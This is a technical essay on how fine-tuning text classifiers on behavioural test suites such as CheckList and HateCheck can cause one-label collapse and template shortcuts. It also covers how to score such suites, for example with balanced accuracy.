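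*CAMA* (2026), which concerns models that relate images to text, considers batches in which every example has the same most probable label. It proves that the shared label's average probability is at least e^(−L), where L is the batch's average entropy, because the largest probability in any distribution with entropy H is at least e^(−H). This bound is 0.905 when L = 0.1 and approaches 1 as L approaches zero. The proof also shows that lowering the entropy through the raw scores widens the most probable label's lead, so the shared label remains the most probable.

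This proof shows how a bias grows once the whole batch shares it. In a mixed batch, the same argument implies that negative predictions become more negative and positive ones more positive, which would leave the labels unchanged. One label can take over only if the texts influence each other through the shared weights.

This could happen through the bias in the last layer. Suppose the model is 90% confident about each of 100 pairs that agree, and labels 60 of them negative and 40 positive. Each pair pushes the bias equally hard towards its own label, so the net push is towards "negative". Some borderline positive texts may then become negative, which strengthens the push. Training also adjusts the other weights, however, and those changes may instead move the two groups further apart.

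Pairs that disagree can upset the balance too. By the formulas above, at a confidence of 0.97, a disagreement pushes the bias towards the original's label about eight times as hard as an agreement does. If misspellings turn negative predictions into positive ones more often than the reverse, the net push is towards "negative", even with a fixed target.

Some evidence suggests that an initial imbalance matters. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) compares the labels that image classifiers predicted before and after entropy minimisation, using medical images and ordinary photographs. Collapse was more likely when the initial shares of the predicted labels were further from the true shares. This differs slightly from one label simply being in the majority, because a model that calls 60% of tweets negative may be right.

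*ZeroSiam* (2025) adds that the risk is higher for weaker models, whose lower accuracy makes the entropy gradients less reliable. A sentiment model that is accurate on one dataset may be weak in this sense on a test suite. Luz de Araujo and Roth's model classified 91.7% of the film reviews correctly, but their combined score implies an average pass rate of about 60% on the suite, whose unlabelled texts include tweets about airlines.

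*ZeroSiam* also describes a shortcut that lowers the entropy without collapse, by inflating the raw scores. If the difference between two scores doubles from 2 to 4, the model's confidence rises from 0.88 to 0.98 and the entropy falls from 0.365 to 0.090, but the label stays the same. With the invariance loss, doubling the scores in this example lowers the average loss only if fewer than about 12% of the pairs disagree, because the loss on a disagreeing pair rises from 1.89 (scores of 2 and −2) to 3.95 (scores of 4 and −4). This larger loss may increase the pressure to remove the remaining disagreements by ignoring the text.

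*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) instead attributes the collapse to one label to examples that produce large, noisy gradients, and keeps only low-entropy examples for training. With two labels, a pair whose predictions agree pushes the model hardest at a confidence of about 0.82, and less than half as hard at 0.97. Most texts in the sentiment suite would therefore have contributed little at first if their confidence was near the average. An early shift would then more likely have come from the pairs that disagreed or from a minority of uncertain texts.

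Luz de Araujo and Roth examined the labels their model predicted after training, so they can't establish the order of events. Recording the label shares and average confidence at each step would help. If confidence rose while the shares stayed the same, and one label took over only later, disagreements would be a less likely cause of the first shift.

A growing bias in the last layer can't fully explain their case either, because it would push every text towards the same label. Their model ended up labelling nearly all film reviews negative and nearly all of the suite's MFT sentences positive, so it must still have used something in the text to distinguish the two.

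## The experiment that found one-label predictions

Luz de Araujo and Roth wanted to know whether training a model on some of a suite's tests also improves it on the others, so they repeatedly left tests out of training and then ran the trained model on them. When they left out a whole test type, the scores rarely beat those of a model that had never trained on the suite. They suspected that models trained without minimum functionality tests (MFTs) were passing the other tests by always predicting the same label. To check this for sentiment, they counted the labels one such model predicted.

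### Three tasks and their suites

The study uses three suites that Ribeiro and colleagues published with CheckList and pairs each with a large set of ordinary data. It pairs the sentiment suite with the film reviews of SST-2. It pairs the question-pair suite with Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where the model decides whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. The reading comprehension suite goes with SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia excerpts.

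| | Sentiment | Question pairs | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT-base | BERT-base | BERT-large |
| Ordinary training examples | 67,000 | 363,000 | 87,000 |
| Ordinary test examples | 436 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| MFTs | 68,000 | 46,000 | 10,000 |
| Invariance tests (INVs) | 8,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Directional tests (DIRs) | 9,000, without labels | 13,000, with labels | none |
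| Source of the INVs and DIRs | airline tweets and templates | QQP | SQuAD |

The MFTs all come from templates. For question pairs and reading comprehension, the INVs and DIRs are edited versions of ordinary data, so training on the suite continues with text similar to what the model was first trained on. A sentiment model, by contrast, is trained first on film reviews and then on airline tweets and template sentences.

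The sentiment suite also has two labels that SST-2 lacks, "neutral" and "not negative". The model outputs probabilities only for "positive" and "negative", so the researchers counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds.

They used about half of each suite for training, a quarter for choosing settings and a quarter for testing. They compared three procedures for including the suite in training, each with eight training methods (one plain, seven with an added technique), for a total of 24 combinations per task. The degenerate solutions they describe all come from the standard procedure, in which the model trains first on ordinary data and then on the suite alone. The other two procedures mix ordinary data into the suite training.

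### Sentiment: one label for each kind of text

The sentiment model that the researchers examined had trained on SST-2 and then, with the plain method, on INVs and DIRs only. These are the shares of negative labels:

| Texts | Predicted negative | Truly negative |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 test sentences | 95.18% | 47.25% |
| MFTs | 0.29% | 43.42% |

The researchers don't report this model's accuracy, but it must be between 42.4% and 52.1%. Of the 436 SST-2 test sentences, 206 were truly negative, and the model called 415 negative and 21 positive. If all 21 positive predictions were right, the model also got all 206 negative sentences right, for a total of 227 correct answers. If all 21 were wrong, it got only the other 185 negative sentences right.

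The same reasoning works for any classifier with two labels. If it gives one label to a share *a* of the texts, and a share *t* should have that label, its accuracy lies between |*a* + *t* − 1| and 1 − |*a* − *t*|.

Even the best case is slightly worse than answering "positive" every time, which would be right for 52.8% of the sentences. Before suite training, the model classified 400 of the 436 sentences (91.7%) correctly. With only 36 errors, it can't have labelled more than 242 sentences negative, so suite training must have switched at least 173 predictions from positive to negative.

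The model must have mislabelled at least 43.1% of the MFTs, because 43.42% were truly negative and it labelled only 0.29% negative. The real figure is probably higher, since a model that nearly always answers "positive" also fails the MFTs that require "neutral".

Luz de Araujo and Roth conclude that the model had adopted the degenerate solution, but with a different label for each domain, predicting negative for the film reviews and positive for the suite. This rule passes invariance tests as easily as a single label does. If a test replaces "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet about flying, the text is still a tweet about flying, so the predicted label stays the same. No test pairs a film review with a tweet, so no loss penalises the model for treating the two differently. The second stage of training contained no film reviews, so their label was a by-product of fitting the model to the suite.

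It isn't clear how the model told the domains apart. Film critics write "A sensitive, moving, brilliantly constructed work", while the templates produce sentences like "I didn't love the food", and the two differ in vocabulary, length and structure. The researchers' count for the suite covers only MFTs, so the model may have given the airline tweets either label.

The original model labelled between 170 and 242 of the 436 film reviews negative (39% to 56%), so it did not strongly favour either label on them. If the collapse grew out of an initial imbalance, that imbalance was probably among the tweets and templates used in the second stage, for which the study does not include label shares.

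The label counts also don't show how much the model had forgotten. If it gave clearly negative reviews a 0.99 probability of being negative and clearly positive ones 0.70, it could still rank reviews by sentiment, and moving the threshold between the two labels would recover much of its accuracy. It may instead have given all reviews about the same probability. The AUROC on SST-2, which measures ranking, would distinguish the two cases.

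### Question pairs: no collapse

The researchers made the same check on a question-pair model trained on QQP and then on INVs and DIRs only. The model labelled 58.70% of the QQP test pairs "not duplicate", against a true share of 63.25%, and 64.47% of the MFT pairs, against a true share of 52.46%. It therefore predicted "not duplicate" too often on the MFTs and slightly too rarely on QQP, but it did not collapse to one label on either.

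These figures don't prove that the model still worked well. By the formula above, its QQP accuracy could have been from 22% to 95%, and a model that guessed at random with these frequencies would be right about 52% of the time. A label share near the true one is therefore weak evidence of success, although a very lopsided share is strong evidence of failure when the true share is balanced.

Luz de Araujo and Roth suggest that the labels in the DIRs may have kept the model from predicting one label for every case. About 13,000 of the roughly 16,000 cases in the INVs and DIRs required a particular answer, and a model that always gave the same answer would have failed many of them.

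This is a reasonable explanation, but the question-pair and sentiment models also differed in other ways. The question-pair model had trained on more than five times as much ordinary data, and its INVs and DIRs were edited QQP pairs, a kind of text on which it was already 91.3% accurate. Either difference might have helped. Training the question-pair model on its 3,000 INVs alone would have tested the explanation more directly.

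### Reading comprehension: the first word, a full stop or nothing

Among models trained on labelled tests, accuracy fell most on reading comprehension. The usual measure for SQuAD is exact match, the share of answers that match an accepted answer word for word. BERT-large scored 84.58% after training on SQuAD alone. After plain training on the full suite, it scored 3.82%, or roughly 190 correct answers out of 5,000.

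The researchers read the outputs of models trained this way and found that some answered with the first word of the passage, a full stop or an empty string. These models did so on the INVs, where a fixed answer works reasonably well, and on ordinary SQuAD questions, where it is useless. The same models were nearly perfect on the MFTs.

Training on the suite would have looked very successful from the suite results alone. Luz de Araujo and Roth report a combined score, the harmonic mean of exact match and the average pass rate on the suite. The pass rate implied by this score rose from about 56% before suite training to between 86% and 95% afterwards (rounding prevents a more exact figure).

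The 10,000 labelled tests didn't prevent this because a network can easily tell MFT passages from INV passages. A typical MFT has the passage "Maria is an intern. Austin is an editor." and the question "Who is not an intern?" The INVs use real Wikipedia excerpts, such as one on how cyanobacteria entered early cells, with a typing error in the question. A network can therefore learn to answer template questions correctly and give a fixed answer to everything that looks like Wikipedia, which brings the losses on both types of test close to zero.

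The labels therefore constrained the model only on template passages. SQuAD consists entirely of Wikipedia excerpts, and no label in the second stage concerned one, so the fixed answers carried over to the ordinary test set. This explanation goes a little beyond what the researchers established, but it fits their finding that the model failed on the INVs and SQuAD questions together but not on the MFTs.

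A shortage of labelled tests is a less likely explanation. MFTs make up about 83% of the reading comprehension suite and 80% of the sentiment suite, yet the sentiment model trained on all three test types with the plain method reached 82.34% accuracy on SST-2.

That sentiment model may have had a similar fault that the study could not detect. SST-2 contains film reviews, but many of the INVs and DIRs are unlabelled airline tweets. The model could have handled the template sentences correctly and kept most of its accuracy on film reviews while giving every tweet the same label. Such a failure is visible in reading comprehension because the INVs and the ordinary test set contain the same kind of text.

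In reading comprehension, exact match after suite training fell below 4% with five of the eight methods but stayed between 83% and 84.1% with the other three. All eight started from a model trained on SQuAD and then used the same suite, so a working solution was possible.

### How far the evidence goes

For this model, chance in the choice of sentences can't explain the 48-point gap between the predicted and true sentiment shares, because with 436 test sentences the sampling error on a 95% share is about two percentage points. The MFT result is skewed just as far in the opposite direction, which rules out a general shift towards predicting "negative".

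The researchers give label counts for only one sentiment model and one question-pair model, both trained with the plain method. For reading comprehension, they write that "some" models adopted degenerate solutions, without saying how many or which ones. They don't mention repeating any training with a different random seed, which changes the order of the training data and can lead the same procedure to a different model. The experiment therefore shows that a model can collapse under these conditions, but not how often it does. The five low scores in reading comprehension make an isolated accident unlikely there, although they come from different methods rather than repeated runs of one.

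How the researchers chose training settings may have made collapse more likely. For each suite-trained model, they tried 18 combinations of batch size, learning rate and number of passes through the data, and kept the one with the best results on the suite's validation cases, without checking performance on ordinary data. In reading comprehension, they would have chosen a setting that destroyed the model's ability to answer SQuAD questions over one that preserved it, if the first passed slightly more tests.

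The effect on the sentiment model depends on whether its validation cases included MFTs, which the article doesn't specify. If they did, selection should have favoured settings that avoided collapse, but the model collapsed anyway. If they didn't, a one-label classifier would have scored perfectly on the INVs and very likely been selected. The procedure is realistic, because a developer who trusted the suite would make the same choice, but it can't show whether one of the other 17 settings would have produced a working model.

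BERT is much smaller than the language models that many developers now use to classify text, so a result from BERT may not apply to those models.

### Related findings in newer models

There appears to be no published replication of this experiment on a newer text classifier. But researchers have continued to train models for agreement without labels, and some have seen the same kind of failure. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines consistency training as any procedure that encourages a language model to give similar outputs for related inputs without labelled targets. Training on INVs is an early example.

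The closest result comes from Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*. They tested MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google that answers questions about images, on 158 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. It was right 84.2% of the time, but it changed its answer to 14.6% of the questions when the researchers reworded them. To correct this, they trained the model only to give the same probabilities for both wordings. Within one pass through the training data, it was answering "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy had dropped to chance. Adding a loss based on the correct answers prevented this.

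Their loss was the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the predictions in both directions. Unlike Luz de Araujo and Roth's invariance loss, it has no entropy term and so didn't reward confidence, but the model still collapsed. This result suggests that collapse doesn't require a loss that rewards confidence, though such a loss may make it more likely.

The result may also rule out a shift in the last layer's bias as the cause of the collapse. Sadanandan and Behzadan's method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added modules, which amount to about 0.1% of the model's parameters and are in its middle layers. If the run that collapsed used the same setup, the last layer's bias can't have changed.

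This evidence is limited because Sadanandan and Behzadan encountered the collapse before settling on their final method and give no detailed results for it. They also studied only one model and one type of question, and the model received images as well as text. Their account does show that collapse can occur in models newer than BERT, even when a model starts out fairly accurate on the task it is being trained on.

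A less direct parallel comes from mathematics. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and every solution with the most common final answer received a reward, whether or not that answer was correct.

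When the researchers trained the model on about 17,400 competition problems and rewarded agreement, its accuracy on separate test problems at first rose about as fast as it did when they rewarded correct answers. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, while the reward for agreement jumped. By the end, the model answered nearly every problem with a string of essentially random text followed by the same final answer.

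The researchers point out that this strategy is optimal for the reward they chose. Their setting is very different from text classification, because the model writes out its solutions and has an unlimited range of possible answers. But they tracked accuracy throughout training, which Luz de Araujo and Roth did not report doing. The resulting curves show that training for agreement can improve a model for hundreds of steps before its accuracy collapses, so a developer who checks accuracy only early on could miss the collapse.

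Training without labels doesn't always end this way. When Shafayat and colleagues applied the same method to just 30 competition problems, accuracy on those problems did not collapse. *Flip-Flop Consistency* reports that its method makes answers more consistent without reducing task performance. The method relies on earlier findings that an answer is more likely to be correct if the model gives it under many wordings, while wrong answers tend to be scattered. If so, pulling scattered answers towards the common one should correct more mistakes than it creates, as long as the common answer still depends on the question. As of October 2026, researchers have not settled when such training works, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026). The paper lists collapse among the known failures, along with reinforcing the model's existing preferences and losing correct answers when the majority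 is wrong.

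## Conditions that produce shortcuts and one-label predictions

Missing labels are the best-supported explanation for one-label predictions, but a model can also learn shortcuts from correctly labelled tests. If every case of a functionality has the same label, or if a detail of the wording reveals the label, the model can pass without doing the task. How much this harms its performance on ordinary text depends partly on how closely that text resembles the test suite.

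### Training signals without correct labels

A sentiment classifier that always predicts the same label can minimise the invariance and directional losses. However, the only direct evidence that training without labels can produce one-label predictions comes from one sentiment model and the medical model that answered "Yes" to every question.

Training on labelled examples doesn't prevent one-label predictions if all the labels are the same. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) briefly trained natural language inference models on challenge datasets, each designed to expose a particular weakness. They left out a dataset about antonyms because all its examples have the label "contradiction". They reasoned that a model would learn to predict the majority label, doing well on the challenge data and badly on ordinary data. They give no measurements for this case, but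 always answering "contradiction" would bring the training loss close to zero.

A developer who repairs one failure at a time could also produce a classifier that predicts only one label. Suppose a classifier fails on "I didn't love the food", and the developer trains it further only on sentences from that template. Every label in the new data is negative, so the classifier can fit the data by labelling every input negative.

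### One label for each functionality

Most suites combine functionalities with different labels, so a model that always predicts the same label fails many of the labelled tests. In HateCheck, a suite for hate speech detection, 18 functionalities contain only hateful cases and the other 11 contain only non-hateful ones. A model therefore has to use both labels to pass both kinds, but it can choose the right label by recognising which functionality a case belongs to. This is easy when many of the cases come from the same template.

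Contrasting functionalities, whose cases look alike but need different labels, expose the weakness of this strategy. The suite for question pairs has two that use nearly identical templates. One pairs "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" with "Is Sophia dating Natalie?", which are duplicates because the order of the names doesn't matter. The other pairs "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" with "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?", which are not duplicates.

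If a model trains on the dating pairs but not the lying pairs, the rule "swapped names mean duplicate" fits every training case but mislabels every lying pair. Training only on the lying pairs favours the opposite rule. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that models had great difficulty generalising from one of these functionalities to the other. Models could even do better when the researchers left the whole functionality class out of training, because the models then could not learn either rule.

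Training on both functionalities forces the model to use the verb if the labels are correct. The published suite originally labelled the pairs about lying "duplicate" too, apparently by mistake, and the two researchers corrected it. With the original labels, a model following the rule about swapped names would have passed both functionalities, while one that interpreted the questions correctly would have failed one.

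*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) measured how such training affects each label. The researchers suspected that language inference models predict that a second sentence follows from the first whenever the first contains all its words. MNLI, a training set of about 393,000 sentence pairs, has 2,158 pairs that support this rule and only 261 that contradict it. The researchers therefore built HANS, a challenge set with 30 templates. The second sentence reuses words from the first in every template, but the first entails the second in only half of them.

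A BERT model trained on MNLI predicted "entailment" for most of HANS. It was right on nearly all the entailed cases, but its accuracy on the others ranged from 0 to 50%, depending on the template. For example, it predicted that "the judge called the lawyer" entails "the lawyer called the judge".

McCoy and colleagues then retrained BERT on MNLI and 30,000 new examples from the same 30 templates. It did very well on HANS, and its accuracy on MNLI hardly changed (from 84.1% to 84.4%). To check whether it had memorised the templates, they repeated the training five times, each time withholding six templates and testing the model on those. The table gives BERT's accuracy on some of the withheld templates.

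| Withheld template | Correct answer | Trained on MNLI only | With the other templates added |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist." / "The artist mentioned the senators." | Not entailed | 0% | 100% |
| "The managers heard the secretary resigned." / "The managers heard the secretary." | Not entailed | 2% | 10% |
| "The actor and the professor shouted." / "The professor shouted." | Entailed | 98% | 38% |
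| "The athlete who the judges saw called the manager." / "The judges saw the athlete." | Entailed | 98% | 20% |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists." / "The tourists supported the authors." | Entailed | 100% | 0% |

The added examples improved accuracy on the "not entailed" label, by a large margin in one case, but lowered accuracy on all three entailed templates. An average would hide that decline. For example, accuracy on the first and fourth templates combined rises from 49% to 60%, although the model now gets most of the entailed cases wrong.

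The passive sentences in the last row are another example of contrasting functionalities. The training data still included pairs like "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers", where the second sentence doesn't follow. McCoy and colleagues think BERT may have learned that a passive first sentence always means "not entailed". For the other two entailed templates, it may have learned a broader association between repeated words and "not entailed".

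Some of what BERT learned did carry over to new examples. It did well on withheld templates that begin with an adverb, where "certainly" and "probably" lead to different answers, and it improved on a separate dataset of comparisons with different vocabulary. Training on templates can therefore weaken a broad shortcut while creating narrower ones.

### How far training on HateCheck carried over

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HATECHECK*, applied the same idea to a whole behavioural test suite. They fine-tuned BERT on one of two tweet datasets, with about 25,000 and 100,000 examples, and then on part of HateCheck. In separate runs, they held out each of the suite's 29 functionalities, 11 functionality classes and seven identity groups, such as women or immigrants.

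Accuracy rose significantly on held-out functionalities compared with models trained only on tweets, and it rose even more on held-out identity groups. It fell slightly on held-out classes. The abstract lists this as a decrease, but differences of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.72 and 0.17 for the two collections).

The success with identity groups is weaker evidence of understanding than it may seem. As the researchers point out, the same templates generate the cases for every group, so a held-out case may differ from a training case only in the group's name. A model that has learned to label sentences as hateful when they begin with "I hate" and name a group can do the same for a new group without any information about that group.

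The distribution of labels may also explain why the models could handle a held-out functionality but not a held-out class. Eight of the eleven classes, containing 22 of the 29 functionalities, each have only one label. When the researchers held out one of those 22, the models could still learn the correct label from the rest of its class. For instance, a model that had learned to treat swapped letters as a sign of hate could pass the cases with missing letters by the same shortcut. The study pools the results of all 29 functionalities, so it can't confirm this. Comparing those 22 with the other seven would be a simple test.

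The later study of three tasks found a similar decline as the held-out tests became less like the training tests. The table covers models that Luz de Araujo and Roth trained with the plain method, first on ordinary data and then on the suite. Each score combines the results on both.

| Tests held out of training | Sentiment | Question pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 93.3 |
| One functionality at a time | 86.6 | 80.1 |
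| One functionality class at a time | 81.0 | 75.8 |
| One test type at a time | 66.0 | 73.7 |
| No suite training at all | 72.9 | 74.7 |

With sentiment, unlike hate speech, training on the suite clearly helped even with held-out classes, so how far such training carries over depends on the task and the suite. In both columns, the top row is far too optimistic as a prediction of how a model will handle something the suite doesn't cover.

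Training on HateCheck made both hate speech models worse at classifying ordinary tweets. Their macro F1 fell significantly on both collections of tweets. Macro F1 is the average of the scores for the two labels, each calculated from the model's false alarms and misses, so it gives the hateful tweets as much weight as the rest even though they are only 5 to 6% of the total.

A high score on HateCheck depended little on whether a model had learned the task. A BERT model trained only on HateCheck did about as well on new HateCheck cases as models trained first on labelled tweets and then on HateCheck, but it did far worse on the tweets themselves.

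### Wording that reveals the label

Luz de Araujo and Roth also looked for the tweets whose predictions had changed most after training on HateCheck. One was a harmless request for a scholarship, with spaces between the letters in its first half. The model's probability for the correct label, "non-hateful", fell from 98.46% before the training to 1.39% afterwards.

The researchers attribute the shortcut to HateCheck's five functionalities for unusual spelling, including one for spaces between letters, because all their cases are hateful. These cases test whether a classifier detects hateful messages disguised to get past a filter. However, the suite contains no harmless messages with the same disguise, so a classifier that labels any text with spaced-out letters as hateful passes every spaced-letter case.

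They based this interpretation on a single tweet, chosen because it was informative, and did not test the interpretation further. They could have restored the normal spacing to see whether the prediction recovered, or added spaces to a few hundred harmless tweets. Another of their examples fits the explanation. In the larger collection, the harmless tweet with the biggest drop, from 97.69% to 0.10%, is mostly invented words, some with digits in the middle. HateCheck also has a functionality in which digits replace letters, as in "h4te", and its cases are all hateful too.

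The same association can improve predictions. The predicted probability that a hateful tweet with a misspelt slur was hateful rose from 4.76% to 99.75%, perhaps because the model had seen misspellings in the suite. A model that treats any odd spelling as hateful would also improve on tweets like this one, and the improvement would look like progress.

The researchers suggested that training on invariance tests might prevent such shortcuts. A test that pairs a tweet with a version with added spaces would penalise a model for changing its answer, but a model that labelled both versions hateful would still pass.

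Sometimes an ordinary word reveals the label. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two older neural networks on a challenge dataset about numerical reasoning. In one example, Tim has 350 pounds of cement, and the model must decide whether it follows that he has less than 750 pounds. One network needed only 100 training examples to become as accurate on this dataset as it had been on ordinary data, but its accuracy on ordinary data dropped substantially.

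It seemed unlikely that a network could learn to reason about numbers from so few examples, so the researchers looked for an easier way to solve the dataset. They found three rules that get 82% of its 7,596 examples right without comparing any numbers:

- If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction".
- If the second sentence contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral".
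- If only the first sentence contains one, answer "entailment".

The dataset has equal numbers of neutral, entailment and contradiction examples. By Liu and colleagues' counts, the rules correctly label all the neutral examples and 97% of the entailments, but only 49% of the contradictions. The researchers don't break down the networks' own accuracy by label, so it isn't certain that the networks used these rules. If they did, most of their errors would be on contradictions.

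A model can use a fixed position as a shortcut, just as it can use a word. In another of their experiments, each reading passage in the challenge data had a misleading sentence added to the end. After training on 400 such examples, one model recovered more than 60% of the accuracy it had lost to the added sentences, but became less accurate on normal passages. The researchers think it probably learned that the misleading sentence always comes last. A model that ignores the last sentence will miss the answer whenever it appears there in a normal passage.

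Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, built a numerical dataset in which phrases such as "more than" don't reveal the label on their own, so a model must use the numbers to pass. If a marriage lasted more than 7 years, it lasted more than 2 years, but whether it lasted more than 8 is unknown. If it lasted less than 5 years, the claim that it lasted more than 7 is a contradiction.

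Their BERT model still failed to generalise to numbers outside its training range. The researchers point out that testing only within that range, as in the original inoculation method, might have hidden this failure. They also tested pairs like "lend Italy some of their land" and "lend some of their land to Italy". For these pairs, the model needed to train on a fairly large variety of complicated sentences before it could handle others like them.

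The size of a template dataset is a poor guide to its variety. Rozen and colleagues generated about 602,000 numerical examples, but used only 30 templates for the first sentence.

Matton and colleagues found that newer and larger models can also rely on such wording. They added a telltale remark to wrong solutions to mathematics problems and controlled how often it appeared with each label, so their experiment is stronger evidence for this condition than the scholarship tweet.

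### Suite text that is easy to tell apart from ordinary text

A network that recognises template text can learn separate rules for it, as happened with the reading comprehension models. The effect on ordinary data seems to depend on whether the suite also contains correctly labelled text that resembles ordinary data. The next table compares accuracy on ordinary data before and after Luz de Araujo and Roth trained their models on the full suites with the plain method.

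| Task | Before | After | Suite text that resembles the ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question pairs | 91.3% | 89.4% | Edited Quora questions, mostly with labels |
| Sentiment | 91.7% | 82.3% | Little: the suite has airline tweets and templates, the ordinary data film reviews |
| Reading comprehension | 84.6% | 3.8% | Edited Wikipedia questions, without labels |

Resemblance between the suite and the ordinary text doesn't protect a model by itself, because the worst result occurred when both stages used Wikipedia text. Resemblance without labels may do harm by letting fixed answers carry over to the ordinary data. The evidence for this condition is the weakest of the four. The three tasks also differ in their models, the amount of training data and the kind of answer, and no experiment has varied only the resemblance.

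A clear difference between the two kinds of text could also limit the damage in principle, if the network recognised template sentences perfectly and applied its new rules only to them. The scholarship tweet suggests why this doesn't happen reliably. The tweet as a whole is nothing like a HateCheck template, but it shares one unusual feature with some of them, and this was apparently enough to reverse the prediction.

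After training on HateCheck, each of the two hate speech models still did better than the other on the tweet dataset it had started with. Luz de Araujo and Roth conclude that the models had lost only part of what they had learned about ordinary tweets.

### When one label is enough

Only some of these conditions permit a one-label solution, namely those where a single answer could satisfy the loss on all the training data. This happens if the data have no correct labels, as with the invariance tests, or if all the labels are the same, as with the antonym dataset.

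When both labels are present, a constant answer costs more. If a share *t* of the examples has one label and the rest have the other, a classifier that returns the same probabilities for every text has an average loss of at least

−*t* · log *t* − (1 − *t*) · log(1 − *t*).

With two labels, the entropy of the label distribution is 0 nats if all the labels are the same, 0.199 if 95% are, and 0.693 if they are evenly split. If all the labels are the same, a model can solve the task by always predicting that label. At 95%, the loss from a constant prediction is already so low that a model may be slow to learn anything better. Less extreme imbalances can still bias a model, like the one that learned to favour option C.

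In the HateCheck study, the researchers weighted the loss so that the two labels counted equally. With this weighting, a model that gives every input the same output can't achieve a loss below 0.693. A model that linked each template to its label could bring the loss close to zero, so training favoured that shortcut over predicting a single label. The published examples are consistent with this, because the predictions for some tweets moved strongly towards "hateful" and others moved strongly away from it.

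When a suite uses both labels overall, a functionality with only one label, or wording that reveals the label, therefore favours a narrower shortcut, in which the model predicts a single label for part of the data. All 760 cases with unusual spelling in HateCheck are hateful, so a model can classify them correctly from the spelling alone. A model can also give a fixed answer to all unlabelled text that it recognises as a separate group, as some of the reading comprehension models did.

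Predicting one label for an entire test set doesn't prove that a classifier always predicts that label. McCoy and colleagues' original BERT model predicted "entailment" for most of HANS, where every sentence pair has overlapping words, the feature that triggered the shortcut. On MNLI, the same model used all three labels and was 84% accurate.

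## Minimum functionality tests as a guard

Unlike an invariance test, a minimum functionality test (MFT) specifies the correct label. A classifier that always predicts the same label therefore passes only the cases where that label is correct, and its pass rate on a set of MFTs equals the share of those cases in the set.

A few cases are enough to expose a classifier that has collapsed to a single label. Suppose a tester writes ten positive and ten negative sentences. The collapsed classifier gets all ten of one kind wrong. A classifier that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten negative sentences wrong only about once in ten million attempts (0.2¹⁰). Errors on sentences from a single template are far from independent, so the sentences should differ in structure as well as vocabulary.

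Minimum functionality tests guard against degenerate solutions only if they include every label, and a single test often doesn't. Ribeiro and colleagues ran two negation tests on question pairs that each had only one correct label. In the first, the answer is always "not duplicate", as when a question about becoming "a biased person" is paired with one about becoming "a person who is not biased". In the second, it is always "duplicate", as when "a positive person" is paired with "a person who is not negative". RoBERTa failed none of the cases in the first test, which on its own would suggest that it had mastered negation, but it failed 88.6% in the second.

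BERT failed 18.6% of the cases in the first test and 81.6% in the second. It therefore answered "not duplicate" for about 81% of the pairs that differ in meaning and about 82% of the pairs that don't. Across the two tests, its answers were almost unrelated to the correct ones, although the first result alone suggests a fairly good model.

The wording of a minimum functionality test (MFT) must not reveal the label, or a model can pass without doing the task. Models fine-tuned on HateCheck, for example, apparently learned that odd spelling means hate. The test sentences should also resemble the text the classifier will handle. Some reading comprehension models that were nearly perfect on template MFTs still gave fixed answers to questions about Wikipedia.

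### How to score HateCheck

*HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) describes 3,728 test cases, of which 2,563 (68.8%) are hateful and 1,165 are not. It has a separate functional test for each of 11 non-hateful functionalities, most of which resemble hate speech. They include denouncements that quote a hateful statement, slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed, and insults aimed at objects such as cauliflower.

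The researchers tested two commercial services, Perspective from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw and SiftNinja from the moderation company Two Hat, and two BERT models. They had fine-tuned the BERT models on the two tweet collections that Luz de Araujo and Roth later used. The first three columns of the table give the four systems' published accuracies in per cent. The last two columns average the same results in other ways, and the last two rows add the one-label classifiers.

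| Classifier | Hateful cases | Non-hateful cases | All cases | Average of the 29 tests | Average of the two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 89.5 | 48.2 | 76.6 | 76.9 | 68.9 |
| BERT, smaller collection | 75.5 | 36.0 | 63.2 | 63.5 | 55.8 |
| BERT, larger collection | 65.5 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 61.4 | 57.0 |
| SiftNinja | 9.0 | 86.6 | 33.2 | 36.6 | 47.8 |
| Always "hateful" | 100 | 0 | 68.8 | 62.1 | 50.0 |
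| Always "non-hateful" | 0 | 100 | 31.2 | 37.9 | 50.0 |

A classifier that labels everything hateful gets a larger share of all cases right than either BERT model. If each test counts equally, it scores 62.1%, between the two models, because 18 of the 29 tests consist of hateful cases. So an overall score of 63% on HateCheck, without a breakdown by label, could come from a model that has learned something about hate speech or from one that ignores the text.

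Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two labels, removes this advantage. Every one-label classifier scores 50% on it, or 1/K with K labels, whatever the mix of cases. Balanced accuracy also reverses the order of the two BERT models, because the one with the higher overall score got its lead by labelling more cases hateful. Random guessing also scores about 50%, but the accuracy on each label distinguishes it from a one-label classifier. A one-label classifier gets 100% on one label and 0% on the other, while random guessing gets about 50% on each.

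Newer models can also be biased towards the hateful label. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions (2025)* reports HateCheck errors for three language models prompted without fine-tuning. Llama-3 was wrong on 93.75% of the denouncements that quote hate speech and on 80.47% of those that refer to it without quoting. Its highest error rate on any test of hateful cases was 7.78%. If every test is weighted equally, the published figures imply that it misclassified about 42% of the non-hateful cases and at most about 5% of the hateful ones.

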